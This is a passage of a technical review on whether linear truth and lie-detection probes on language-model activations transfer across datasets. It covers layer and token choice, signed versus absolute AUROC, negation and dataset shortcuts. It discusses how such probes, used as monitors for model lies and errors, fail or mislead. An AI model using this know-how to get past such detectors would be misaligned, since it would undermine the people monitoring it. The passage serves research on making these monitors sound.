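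In Llama 3.3 70B, the Mahalanobis cosine predicted the AUROC of transferred probes with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including some that transferred very well. For example, a probe trained on statements that are true by definition had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. Ying and colleagues attribute the low cosines to noise. The activations have 8,192 dimensions, but most of their variation is in fewer than 100. The ordinary cosine also includes the thousands of other dimensions, where two probes' weights can differ without affecting their scores.

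They argue that the correlation of 0.59 in Azizian and colleagues' data is modest for the same reason. This is plausible, but their own data mostly concern statement truth and lying, so their explanation for the seven question sets remains an inference.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) repeated the test in eight settings that varied the model, layer and concept, including gender and the topic of a text. The R² for Mahalanobis cosine similarity was above 0.93 in every setting, while the R² for ordinary cosine similarity ranged from 0.06 to 0.72.

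They also proved why the relationship is so close. As the product d·c grows, the AUROC rises along an S-shaped curve that flattens near 1. The Mahalanobis cosine with the full covariance also rises along an S-shaped curve, and when d is large the two curves have nearly the same shape. Plotting one against the other therefore gives almost a straight line:

AUROC ≈ 0.5 + 0.56 × Mahalanobis cosine

The line is meant for targets with d above about 20. Even in the worked example, where d is much lower, it gives 0.94 and 0.58, close to the true values of 0.92 and 0.56.

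The R² depends on the choice of covariance and reference probe. When Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte used only the variation within classes, which gives c, the R² fell from 0.98 to 0.83, because the AUROC also depends on d and doesn't rise linearly with c. When they took the target's reference direction from difference of means instead of logistic regression, it fell to 0.79.

Every dataset measured had a d above 20, but these figures probably overstate how separable the data are. They come from the half of each dataset that the probes were trained on, and in the 70-billion-parameter model the truthfulness datasets had fewer training examples than dimensions, so nearly perfect separation was to be expected. On new examples, a d of 20 would mean an AUROC indistinguishable from 1, whereas an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a d of only about 2.3.

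The Mahalanobis cosine also can't forecast transfer to an unlabelled dataset. Calculating it requires a probe trained on the target, which requires target labels, and a researcher with those labels could measure the AUROC directly. It is useful for explaining a score that is already known. A low value means the two probes rank the target's examples differently, but it doesn't show whether the source probe missed the truth feature or picked up noise along with it. A high value is equally compatible with a shared shortcut and a shared truth feature.

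### Simple and complex datasets

In the worked example, the features that are informative in A are a subset of those in B, and transfer is better from A to B. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck simulated pairs of datasets where the informative points in one were a small part of those in the other. Classifiers also transferred better from the dataset with fewer informative points, in one case even when both had the same level of noise. A classifier trained on the dataset with more informative points gave weight to points that held only noise in the other.

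In *Probing transfer learning with a model of synthetic correlated datasets*, Gerace, Saglietti and colleagues (2022) found the opposite in neural networks. They generated pairs of datasets from hidden features. The simple dataset had 100 features, and the complex one had 400, including slightly altered versions of the same 100. They trained a two-layer network on one dataset, then kept its first layer fixed and retrained the second layer on the other.

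With few target examples, transfer from the complex dataset to the simple one improved accuracy by more than 10 percentage points over the methods without transfer. Transfer from simple to complex improved it by about 5 points. Results were similar for images of handwritten letters, where the complex dataset had all the letters and the simple one had a selection of them. The datasets have the same number of features in common whichever way the transfer goes, so the amount of overlap can't explain the difference. A network trained on the simple dataset hasn't learned many of the features that the complex one requires.

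Retraining probably explains why the two studies got different results. The second layer of Gerace and colleagues' network was retrained on the target, so it could learn to ignore features that were useless there, and extra features from a complex source did little harm. A truthfulness probe in a transfer matrix keeps its weights, including those for cues that are only noise in the target. The neural network result therefore doesn't show which direction of transfer should work better for probes.

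For a fixed probe, which direction of transfer works better depends on how the extra cues behave. Obeso and colleagues' probes transferred well from long answers to short ones, the complex-to-simple direction. This could be because the extra cues they learned from long answers, such as whether a detail falls in the middle of a paragraph, hardly varied among short answers, like the cue with a variance of 0.01 in dataset A.

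### Limits of the Gaussian model

The formula for AUROC still holds exactly when the true and false examples have different covariances, if Σ is the average of the two. The activations don't have to be Gaussian either, as long as the scores are. Each score is a sum of thousands of numbers, which tends to make its distribution closer to Gaussian.

Real scores are close to Gaussian in many but not all cases. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte measured skewness, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, and excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and higher when extreme values are more common. Skewness was within 0.5 of zero in 73% of cases, and excess kurtosis was within 1 of zero in 79%. Most of the very high kurtosis values came from one dataset, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user.

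Lee and colleagues tested for normality in nine combinations of model and dataset and rejected it every time, for both factual and hallucinated examples. But with thousands of examples, such a test detects even small departures from normality. The departures they measured appear moderate, with skewness of at most 0.55 and distributions usually flatter than a bell curve. A classifier designed for Gaussian classes averaged 0.920, compared with 0.952 for logistic regression, and non-Gaussian structure may explain some of that gap.

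Extreme scores can make the formula badly wrong. Suppose a probe gives 90% of true examples a score of 1 and 90% of false examples a score of −1, and the remaining 10% of each class score 100 or −100 at random. The probe ranks most true-false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is about 0.9. But the outliers inflate the variance so much that the formula gives an AUROC of 0.52. Someone who estimated d and c from that dataset's mean and covariance would wrongly conclude that transfer had failed. Plotting the scores of the target dataset's true and false examples would reveal the outliers.

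## How the choice of layer, token, prompt and score changes the matrix

The formula for transfer takes one set of activations from each dataset, but a language model produces a different set for every layer, token and prompt. Both the distance between true and false examples and the noise around them can change from one set to the next. Two research teams could therefore test the same model on the same datasets and disagree about which direction of transfer works better.

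### Layers and tokens chosen for each target

For their matrix, Orgad and colleagues found the layer and token that gave the best probe for each dataset. They then used the target dataset's layer and token to train the probes from every other dataset. All the scores in a column therefore come from the same layer and token, so it is fair to compare them to see which source transfers best to that target. But the score for transfer from dataset A to dataset B can come from a different layer and token than the score for B to A, so the difference between the two may have little to do with the direction of transfer.

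In the original version of Mistral-7B, errors on MNLI were easiest to detect at the last token of the question, where the AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.84 at the last token of the answer. On TriviaQA, the answer token was much better, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.74 for the question token. If the token is chosen to suit the test dataset, a TriviaQA probe tested on MNLI would use activations from the end of the question. These can show whether the model is likely to succeed, but they come before the answer that the label judges. An MNLI probe tested on TriviaQA would use activations from the end of the answer.

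Using one token for the whole matrix removes this problem, but the choice of token still affects which direction should look better. These are the scores of each dataset's own probe in Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Token probed | TriviaQA | Math |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Last token the model generated | 0.71 | 0.74 |

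If probes transferred perfectly, the gap at the answer token would be the 0.07 described earlier, in favour of TriviaQA to Math. At the end of the question, the gap would be 0.04 in favour of Math to TriviaQA.

### An invented pair of cells

Suppose the best layer is 12 for dataset A and 25 for dataset B, and transfer between them is symmetric at every layer. At layer 12, probes score 0.20 in both directions because they use a feature that has opposite signs in the two datasets. At layer 25, they score 0.85 in both directions.

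| Rule | A to B | B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 throughout | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Layer 25 throughout | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Source's best layer | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Target's best layer | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Target's best layer, absolute AUROC | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Choosing the target's best layer creates a gap of 0.65 between two transfer directions whose scores are equal at every layer. Choosing the source's best layer instead reverses the sign of the gap.

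The last row uses Orgad and colleagues' absolute AUROC, which turns 0.20 into 0.80 and almost removes the gap. One of the two probes still ranks most of its pairs backwards, but anyone who saw only this row would conclude that A and B share a truth direction that works about equally well both ways.

### Signed and absolute AUROC

Orgad and colleagues chose absolute AUROC because it is a reasonable way to test whether two datasets share a feature of either sign, but it is misleading about whether a probe could detect errors or lies.

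Von Klinski and colleagues report signed AUROCs. In one of their datasets, correct answers break a formatting instruction and wrong answers follow it. A probe from earlier work, trained on pairs of truthful and dishonest replies, scored 0.032 on this dataset in Llama 3.3 70B. That was the lowest of ten scores, but as an absolute AUROC it would be 0.968, the second highest.

Researchers can't solve this by fixing the sign in advance. Another probe's designers had reversed its sign because that worked better on their own data. In von Klinski and colleagues' tests, the probe scored 0.956 on the formatting dataset but 0.196 on answers that models gave while playing characters with false beliefs.

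The absolute score may also have distorted Orgad and colleagues' comparison of probes with logits, because their tables give signed scores for the logit-based detectors. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the logit-based detector they used for the comparison scored 0.53 on Winobias, 0.48 on Winogrande and 0.54 on MNLI. A probe with a signed AUROC of 0.35 would be reported as 0.65 and would seem to beat that detector by 0.11 to 0.17.

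Those three datasets make up the common-sense group, so some of the apparent transfer within it could be reversed rankings. Signed scores would show whether it is. The factual-recall group is less exposed to this problem because the logit-based detector scores 0.74 to 0.77 there. A reversed probe would need a signed score below about 0.25 to appear better than the detector.

### Early and late layers

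Truth becomes readable at different layers for different kinds of statements. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of nine datasets. The simplest contained city facts, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Others contained negated facts, pairs of facts, or claims about how many cities in a list belong to a country. Three more contained arithmetic with one, two or three operations, with false answers that were off by at most 10.

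The probe for plain city facts was nearly perfect on its own test set from layer 4. Truth in arithmetic emerged in much later layers, and the probe for one-operation arithmetic still scored only about 0.65 at layer 12. A matrix from layer 12 would therefore have low scores in the row and column for arithmetic, regardless of what arithmetic and city facts have in common in later layers.

A probe can score well on its source dataset at a layer where it transfers badly. At layers 4 to 10, the probe for plain city facts scored close to 0 on negated ones, meaning it ranked nearly every false negation above every true one. It transferred well in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues attribute the reversal to a polarity-dependent feature that dominates the early layers and then fades.

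With signed AUROC, this cell rises from about 0 to a high score in deeper layers. With absolute AUROC, it would start near 1, fall towards 0.5 as the ranking reversed, and then rise again. Transfer would seem to work at layer 7 and fail a few layers later, just as the probe was starting to improve.

### Rules for choosing a layer

Von Klinski and colleagues normally use the earliest layer at which a probe reaches its best score on held-out examples from its own training data. For two probes, this would have meant layers 4 and 5, but they used layers 22 and 36, which gave the best results on a separate dataset of deceptive role-play. The early reversal on city facts suggests this exception was sensible, although it gave those two probes help that the others didn't get.

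Another common rule is to pick the layer where the distance between the average true and false activations is largest relative to the spread within each class. Poulis and colleagues found that this layer varied by task in their datasets.

Ying and colleagues used layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B for their whole matrix, so both directions of transfer are measured at the same layer. But they chose that layer, the type of probe and the way of combining tokens for good average transfer among their ordinary truth datasets. They didn't use their datasets of lies told to please the user and lies that defy the user's expectations to make these choices. This could make the contrast between good transfer among ordinary truths and poor transfer to those lies look somewhat sharper than it would under a neutral selection rule.

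The choice of rule can change a study's conclusion, as Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. Their probes classify questions as answerable or unanswerable, so the results bear on how to measure transfer but not on how models represent truth.

Kamiński and colleagues used four datasets in their main comparison. Two had maths problems, some with information missing. SQuAD 2.0 has questions about passages that may not contain the answer, and SelfAware mixes ordinary questions with ones that nobody can answer. Before measuring transfer, they set a rule for dissociation, their term for a model having separate signals for different datasets. A model met the rule if the average transfer score was at most 0.65, or at least 0.20 below the average score of probes tested on the same dataset they were trained on.

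Four of the six models showed dissociation when one layer was used per model, chosen for the best average score of the datasets' own probes. All six did when each source dataset had the layer that suited it best. The drop grew from 0.145 to 0.213 in Qwen3.6-27B and from 0.153 to 0.244 in Gemma 4 12B, the two models whose result changed.

The common layer can also depend on which datasets are in the matrix. When Kamiński and colleagues added two more datasets, the common layer moved in three of the six models. Across all six, the range of scores between the maths sets and SQuAD 2.0 widened from 0.66–0.94 to 0.38–0.94. In Qwen3.5-9B, the common layer moved from 20 to 29. Transfer from one of the new datasets, another set of unanswerable questions, to one of the maths sets was 0.68 at layer 20 but only 0.52 at layer 29.

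Some results held up better. Transfer between the two maths sets stayed between 0.77 and 0.97 in both directions in all six models.

Choosing the layer using only the source dataset requires no target labels, which a deployed detector would also have to do without. This method is less suitable for studying asymmetry, because the two directions of transfer are again measured at different layers.

### Asking the model to judge the statement

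Poulis and colleagues also tested the effect of an instruction. In one version, the prompt contained only the statement. In the other, it also included a question about whether the statement was correct and ended with "Answer:". The probe used the last token in both versions.

At layer 25, adding the instruction raised the average for probes trained on one-operation arithmetic from 0.96 to 1.0 on plain, negated and paired city facts. Probes trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred weakly to the same facts without an instruction but averaged 0.96 with one.

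The instruction also changed what the probes learned. For these three kinds of fact, the weights learned with and without it were almost at right angles, while differently worded instructions gave similar weights. A low cosine alone is weak evidence of a real difference, but probes trained on bare statements also did much worse at some layers when Poulis and colleagues tested them on the same city facts with the instruction. If two datasets in a matrix use different prompts, a low score between them may therefore reflect the prompts rather than the subject matter.

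Several control prompts suggest that the instruction's effect requires both the question and the cue to answer it. Keeping the question but dropping the word "Answer" gave probes similar to those for bare statements. Keeping "Answer:" but replacing the question with a nonsense sentence, or with a request to read the statement, gave a pattern of transfer like that for bare statements. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference.

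One possible reason is that the model is then about to give its verdict, and the probe detects the coming "yes" or "no". Arithmetic and city facts would share a direction because they call for the same kind of reply, even if the model represents their truth differently when it only reads them. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the model's replies, so their results don't show whether this is the reason. Comparing the probe's scores with the model's verdicts, especially the wrong ones, would test this explanation.

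An instruction may help transfer in one direction more than in the other. With instructions, probes scored high mainly on the simple factual targets, and transfer to the harder factual tasks stayed low with every prompt. In the two Llama models, the gains on simple facts came mainly from probes trained on arithmetic, while in the two Gemma models they came mainly from probes trained on the harder factual tasks.

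### Token position and conversation format

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, kept the facts the same and changed the conversation around them. They put 5,202 true and false statements into three short chat formats, each ending with the assistant's claim, and made longer versions by adding small talk after the claim. The probe always used the last token of the conversation.

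Ichmoukhamedov and Martens tested two models, each with 8 billion parameters. In both, probes trained on plain statements transferred well to short chats but very poorly to longer ones, and probes trained on short chats also failed on the longer ones. A shift in the cut-off can't explain this, because the researchers centred the activations separately for each format and topic.

The information the probe needs is still in the model. The small talk comes after the false claim, so it doesn't change the vector at the end of the claim, and a probe applied to that token would give both versions the same score. The vector at the end of the small talk mainly helps to predict what comes next, and the truth of an earlier claim may matter little for that.

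Ichmoukhamedov and Martens got much better transfer from short to long chats by ending every chat with the same request to consider whether it contained lies, though transfer among the short formats became slightly worse. Ending every chat with an unrelated request to count letters also improved short-to-long transfer, but by less, so part of the improvement comes from giving every chat the same ending.

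Von Klinski and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained two probes on the same true and false statements. The probe trained on bare statements scored 0.628 on the role-play answers. The other probe was trained on the statements presented as the assistant's replies, using the token that marks the end of the reply, and scored 0.899. The format and the token changed together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

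A longer dialogue can reverse a probe's ranking. Kamiński and colleagues built conversations in which a user reveals the details of a task one turn at a time, and labelled each turn by whether the model had enough information yet. Probes trained on single questions work best on such questions at the middle and late layers, but at those layers they scored between 0.20 and 0.55 on these conversations in three of the four models tested.

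Choosing the best layer for the dialogues instead would raise the scores to between 0.77 and 0.85. Those scores come from the first layer or two, where the signal partly reflects surface wording. Using absolute AUROC would turn the 0.20 into 0.80 at the same layer. Either choice would make a failed probe appear to transfer.

### Controls for a comparable matrix

To compare transfer in the two directions fairly, researchers need to use the same layer, kind of token and prompt for both. Kumaran and colleagues kept the layer and token fixed for their verdict probes, so the large asymmetry between MNLI and TriviaQA can't come from choosing the layer to suit the target dataset. But a fixed layer can still favour one dataset. Setting the rule for choosing the layer in advance and repeating the matrix at several layers would show whether an asymmetry persists. If it appears only at layers where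 one dataset's own probe is weak, the model may just not have computed the answer by that point.

Signed AUROC is needed to distinguish a reversed ranking from a correct one, and each direction of transfer needs its own cell. Kamiński and colleagues' dissociation rule uses an average over all the transfer cells, which can be the same whether transfer between each pair of datasets is equally good in both directions or high in one and low in the other. They also publish the full matrices, which show the difference.

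Each score also depends on which examples are in the training and test sets. Kamiński and colleagues trained their probes with three random seeds and resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty. Two of their four original dissociation verdicts were borderline, holding in 93% and 87% of the resamples. If two mirror-image cells have independent standard errors of 0.02, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap of 0.04 could easily be chance.

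## Transfer between sets of true and false statements, and the problem of negation

The case for a general truth feature began with experiments in 2023 on short factual sentences. Probes often transferred well between topics, but many failed when researchers added the word "not" to the sentences.

### Early probes and negated sentences

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell wrote or collected 6,084 true and false statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained small neural networks on the activations for five subjects at a time and tested them on the sixth, with fairly good results.

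Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this with LLaMA 30B and a seventh dataset about capitals. They then tested the probes on negated statements. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and its label changed from true to false. The table gives the accuracy of the best of ten probes at each of three late layers. About half of the sentences were true, so guessing would score about 0.5.

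| Tested on | Trained on | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | The other subjects | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.826 |
| Negated scientific facts | The other subjects | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.408 |
| Negated scientific facts | All subjects, plus negated company statements | 0.601 | 0.568 | 0.526 |

Results for negated company statements were similar, though one of the three probes trained without negations scored slightly above chance. A misplaced cut-off would normally pull accuracy towards 0.5, so an accuracy of 0.373 suggests that the probe gave many false sentences higher scores than true ones.

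Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some feature that accompanies truth in the training data but not elsewhere. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, their shorter account of the work, lists properties that would have fitted the training data about as well as truth. These include being true and containing no negation, and being true and commonly believed.

The probes in the last row of the table did badly even though they were trained on the affirmative version of every test sentence, as well as 550 added negations. Those negations made up only about 3% of the training data, because the seven original datasets hold about 16,000 statements, few of them negated. A probe could therefore get nearly all of its training examples right while handling negation badly.

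Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no truth labels. It trains a probe on pairs of a sentence and its negation, and rewards it for assigning them probabilities that add up to 1 and lie far apart. A probe can meet both conditions by tracking truth or any other property that exactly one sentence in each pair has. The accuracy was only 50% to 57%.

### Marks and Tegmark's datasets

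Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark built datasets that let them vary the topic and the structure of a sentence separately. The simplest one uses the template "The city of [city] is in [country]". Each city appears once with the right country and once with a wrong one. Each country appears about as often in false statements as in true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other.

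A second dataset gives English meanings for Spanish words. Two more compare spelled-out numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, one using "larger than" and the other "smaller than". The city and translation datasets also have negated versions.

The negated statements helped separate truth from probability. In Llama-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability the model gave it was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations. For the negated versions, it was −0.63 and −0.89. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false.

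Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did well on some datasets, including the translations, but did worse than chance on others, especially where probable sentences tend to be false. A probe that does well on both affirmative and negated sentences must therefore use more than the probability of the text.

### Good transfer between subjects and poor transfer between opposites

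The scores below are accuracies for Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probes, as Garg lists them.

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both number datasets | Spanish translations | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Transfer was nearly perfect between number comparisons and Spanish translations, which have almost nothing in common except that their sentences are true or false. A classifier given only the wording scores 0.49 on this pair. But in the 13B model, a probe trained on one of the two number datasets got 93% of the other wrong, even though both contain the same numbers and nearly the same words. A shifted cut-off can't explain this, because Marks and Tegmark centred the activations of each dataset.

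Both successful probes in the table were trained on statements together with their opposites. Adding the opposites improved average accuracy on other datasets. For the city probes, most of the improvement came from negated translations, so the probes may just have learned to handle "not". That explanation doesn't work for the number probes, because the other datasets don't contain comparisons of size. Adding "smaller than" statements seems to have made the probe rely less on some feature that was unrelated to truth in the other datasets.

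In plots of the activations for the two number datasets, true and false statements separated in opposite directions in the 13B model and in a common direction in the 70B model. This seems to support Marks and Tegmark's view that larger models represent truth in a more general way. But the probe's accuracy rose only to 0.55, so the directions were less well aligned than the plots suggest. Accuracy on transfer from cities to negated cities fell from 0.75 in the 13B model to 0.37 in the 70B model. Each score comes from one layer per model, and Poulis and colleagues later found that the effect of polarity depends strongly on the layer.

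The transfer matrix was also far from complete. Marks and Tegmark used only five training sets and never trained a probe on translations or on negated sentences alone. Their results show that transfer is uneven, but they can't establish whether it is asymmetric.

### Changing the model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the directions their probes found. They gave it a few Spanish translations marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one for it to mark. Then they added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the new statement. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model marked false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally marks true ones.

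In the 13B model, the difference-of-means direction from cities and negated cities scored 0.85. Subtracting it from true statements to make them seem false scored 0.97. The logistic regression direction from the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well. A direction can therefore transfer well without having much influence on what the model does.

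The experiments are weaker evidence that these directions represent truth. The difference-of-means direction from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, although its probe detected truth poorly. All the tests used affirmative translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide, so a direction that represented probability could have produced much of the effect.

### A general direction and one that flips

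Marks and Tegmark suggested that a probe trained on city statements might use two features, truth and close association, such as that between Paris and France. This association is present in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so it correlates positively with truth in affirmative sentences and negatively in negated ones.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, developed this kind of account into a simple geometric description. Let τ be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The average activation for each kind of sentence is then roughly

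m + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where m doesn't depend on truth. The general direction t_G separates true from false in the same way for both polarities. The polarity-dependent direction t_P also separates them, but its sign flips when the sentence is negated. It doesn't simply detect the word "not", since a feature that did only that would have the same value for true and false negations.

Researchers can estimate both directions if they have each fact in all four forms. Subtracting the average for false sentences from the average for true ones gives 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative sentences and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. Adding these two differences gives 4t_G, and subtracting the second from the first gives 4t_P. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses this method on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B.

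An online summary also called *Truth is Universal* reports the same two-dimensional pattern in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma. "Universal" here refers to the range of models and doesn't mean that one probe will work on every kind of text.

Bürger and colleagues used these findings to design a probe, which *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes step by step. Using training data labelled for both truth and polarity, they fit one direction that predicts truth by least squares and another that predicts polarity by logistic regression. The probe projects each activation onto both directions and combines the two numbers into a probability. The combined score is still linear in the activation, but negated sentences can have a different cut-off from affirmative ones.

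### A worked example with negation

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is a general truth feature, which averages 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. The second is an association feature, which averages 1.5 when the city is in the country and −1.5 when it isn't. The two vary independently around these averages, each with a variance of 1.

| Sentence | Truth | Association | Score from affirmative-only probe | Score from joint probe |
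|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1.5 | −6.5 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1.5 | −2.5 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −2 |

The best probe for affirmative sentences has weights of (2, 3) and an AUROC of 0.99 on them. For negated sentences, the difference between the true and false averages is (2, −3). The truth feature then adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the signal in the earlier Gaussian formula, but the association feature subtracts 3 × 3 = 9, so the signal is −5 and the AUROC is Φ(−5/√26), or 0.16.

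If the training data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, association averages zero for both true and false sentences. The best joint probe then has weights of (2, 0) and scores 0.92 on both polarities. It does slightly worse than the first probe on affirmative sentences because it doesn't use association, which is a useful cue there.

A few negations aren't enough for this. If they make up 3% of the training data, as in Levinstein and Herrmann's second test on scientific facts, the same method gives a probe that scores only 0.27 on negated sentences. They would have to make up about 10% for the score to reach 0.5. The comparison is only rough, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were neural networks, which can treat negated sentences separately. But it suggests that their second test included too few negations to show that training on them doesn't work.

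The mixture of features alone doesn't make transfer asymmetric. A probe trained on negated sentences has weights of (2, −3) and also scores 0.16 on affirmative ones. A difference in the cue's variance would make transfer asymmetric, as in the earlier example with answer length. If association had a variance of 9 among negated sentences, a probe trained on them would score 0.85 on affirmative sentences, while the affirmative-only probe would score 0.35 on negated ones. None of the negation experiments in this section trained a probe only on negated sentences, so they don't show whether real transfer is asymmetric in this way.

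### Reversed rankings as evidence of a mixed feature

An AUROC well below 0.5 reveals more about a probe than one close to 0.5, because noise alone makes a ranking more random but doesn't reverse it. The probe must be using a feature whose correlation with truth changes sign between the datasets, either alone or mixed with truth itself.

You can't tell from a reversal alone whether the model has a general truth feature. In the worked example, the probe reverses even though that feature is equally strong in all four kinds of sentence. But a probe that used only association would also reverse, and would score even lower on negations, at about 0.02.

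A score of 0.5 is more ambiguous, because it can mean either that the probe's direction is unrelated to truth in the target dataset or that two features cancel out. In the example, reducing the association averages from 1.5 to 1 would give exactly 0.5 in both directions of transfer, even though the two datasets have the same truth feature. If the truth feature gradually gets stronger relative to the association from one layer or model to another, a probe's score can therefore rise from below 0.5, where it ranks statements in reverse, through chance to good transfer.

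In the number comparisons, the counterpart to association is how much the first number exceeds the second. This difference is positive in true "larger than" statements and negative in true "smaller than" ones. If a probe mainly tracked this difference, its predictions would reverse between the two datasets, as they did for the probe in Llama-2-13B. The predictions of a classifier given only the wording reverse completely, with an accuracy of 0.00.

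Training on both polarities removes the influence only of features that change sign with polarity. The direction t_G may itself mix truth with other features that a different change, such as a change of language or speaker, would separate. After testing lie-detection probes, von Klinski and colleagues, including Bürger, called for training data that separate truth from the features that usually accompany it.

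### Negation in more capable models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the failures on negation come mainly from the language model, not from how the probe is trained. For each of six subjects in Bürger and colleagues' data, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions.

Transfer failed on all six subjects in Llama-2-7B. It succeeded on four subjects in each of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on five in Llama-3.1-70B. The original and tuned versions of the three smaller models gave the same results, but transfer succeeded on all six subjects in the tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. The choice of probe made little difference in the more capable models.

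As models improve, the general feature in the worked example seems to become stronger relative to the polarity-dependent one. Bao and colleagues gave this as one reason for leaving Bürger and colleagues' probe out of their main tests. They also found that the probe's outputs closely resembled those of a difference-of-means probe.

The trend is less certain than the counts suggest. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a score of 0.55 counted as much as one of 0.99. The more capable models were also mostly newer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of other changes in training. Marks and Tegmark's results fell from 0.75 for Llama-2-13B to 0.37 for Llama-2-70B, which suggests that size alone may not be enough for transfer.

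Each model's scores also came from a single layer, layer 12 or 13 in the smaller models. Marks and Tegmark found that in Llama-2-13B the directions for cities and negated cities were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. Some of the failures in weaker models might therefore disappear at a later layer.

### Conjunctions and disjunctions

Bao and colleagues also trained probes on all the simple statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes transferred to both kinds of pair, though they did better with "and" on three of the six subjects. Bao and colleagues thought this task required the model to work out the truth of each part and then apply the logical operator.

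The AUROC may not require the second step. Suppose a probe's score rises with the number of true parts in the sentence. It would rank "and" sentences perfectly, because the true ones have two true parts and the false ones have one or none. It would also rank "or" sentences perfectly, because the true ones have one or two true parts and the false ones have none. A test set containing both kinds would be more informative, because a sentence with one true part is false with "and" but true with "or".

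### From statements to answers

Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on the same data also worked on questions and answers in Llama-3.1-8B, using TriviaQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. For MMLU, they gave the model either the correct answer or a wrong one, so the label is closer to statement truth than to answer correctness. For TriviaQA, the model produced 20 answers of its own to each question, so this test shows transfer from statement truth to answer correctness.

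The probes generally did better when several solved examples preceded the question. On MMLU, making three of the five example answers wrong had almost no effect, so the probes seem to have responded to the final answer rather than to the general truthfulness of the text. They also transferred to questions about a supplied passage and to summaries of news articles, where the label depends on the text in the prompt.

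Probes trained on MMLU generally did worse on it than probes trained on simple statements. This is unusual, because a probe trained on the target dataset is normally the benchmark for transfer. The MMLU probes may have had too little training data, with about 4,000 examples for 4,096 dimensions, and expert questions probably give a less clear signal than simple facts. The score of a probe trained on the target dataset can therefore understate how much information about truth the activations contain.

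Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter the TriviaQA answers. Before filtering, 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, so what it had learned from simple statements carried over partly to the model's own answers.

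## Shortcuts in wording and dataset construction

Training on statements together with their negations removes one misleading cue, but datasets can contain many others. For example, true answers may be shorter than false ones or contain certain words more often. A probe that learns such a shortcut still does well on held-out examples from its source dataset, because they contain the same shortcut. On another dataset, the shortcut may be missing or predict the opposite label.

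*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates the problem using a representation that lacks the feature the probe is meant to detect but contains another one. When the two features were unrelated in the data, the probe's accuracy was about 50%. Accuracy rose as the researchers strengthened the correlation between them, even though the representation still lacked the intended feature.

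### How a shortcut makes transfer asymmetric

Suppose datasets A and B share a weak truth feature, whose average is 1 higher for true examples than for false ones. In B, a shortcut separates the two classes by 4. Each feature has a variance of 1 within each class, except where the table says that the shortcut never varies. The earlier Gaussian formula gives these AUROCs:

| Shortcut in A | A's own probe | A to B | B to A |
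|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the same label as in B | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Never varies | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Varies but is unrelated to truth | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Predicts the opposite label | 0.998 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The probe trained on B scores 0.998 on B in every case. If both datasets have the same shortcut, transfer is nearly perfect and looks like evidence of a general truth feature. If the shortcut predicts opposite labels in the two datasets, each probe's predictions are reversed on the other dataset.

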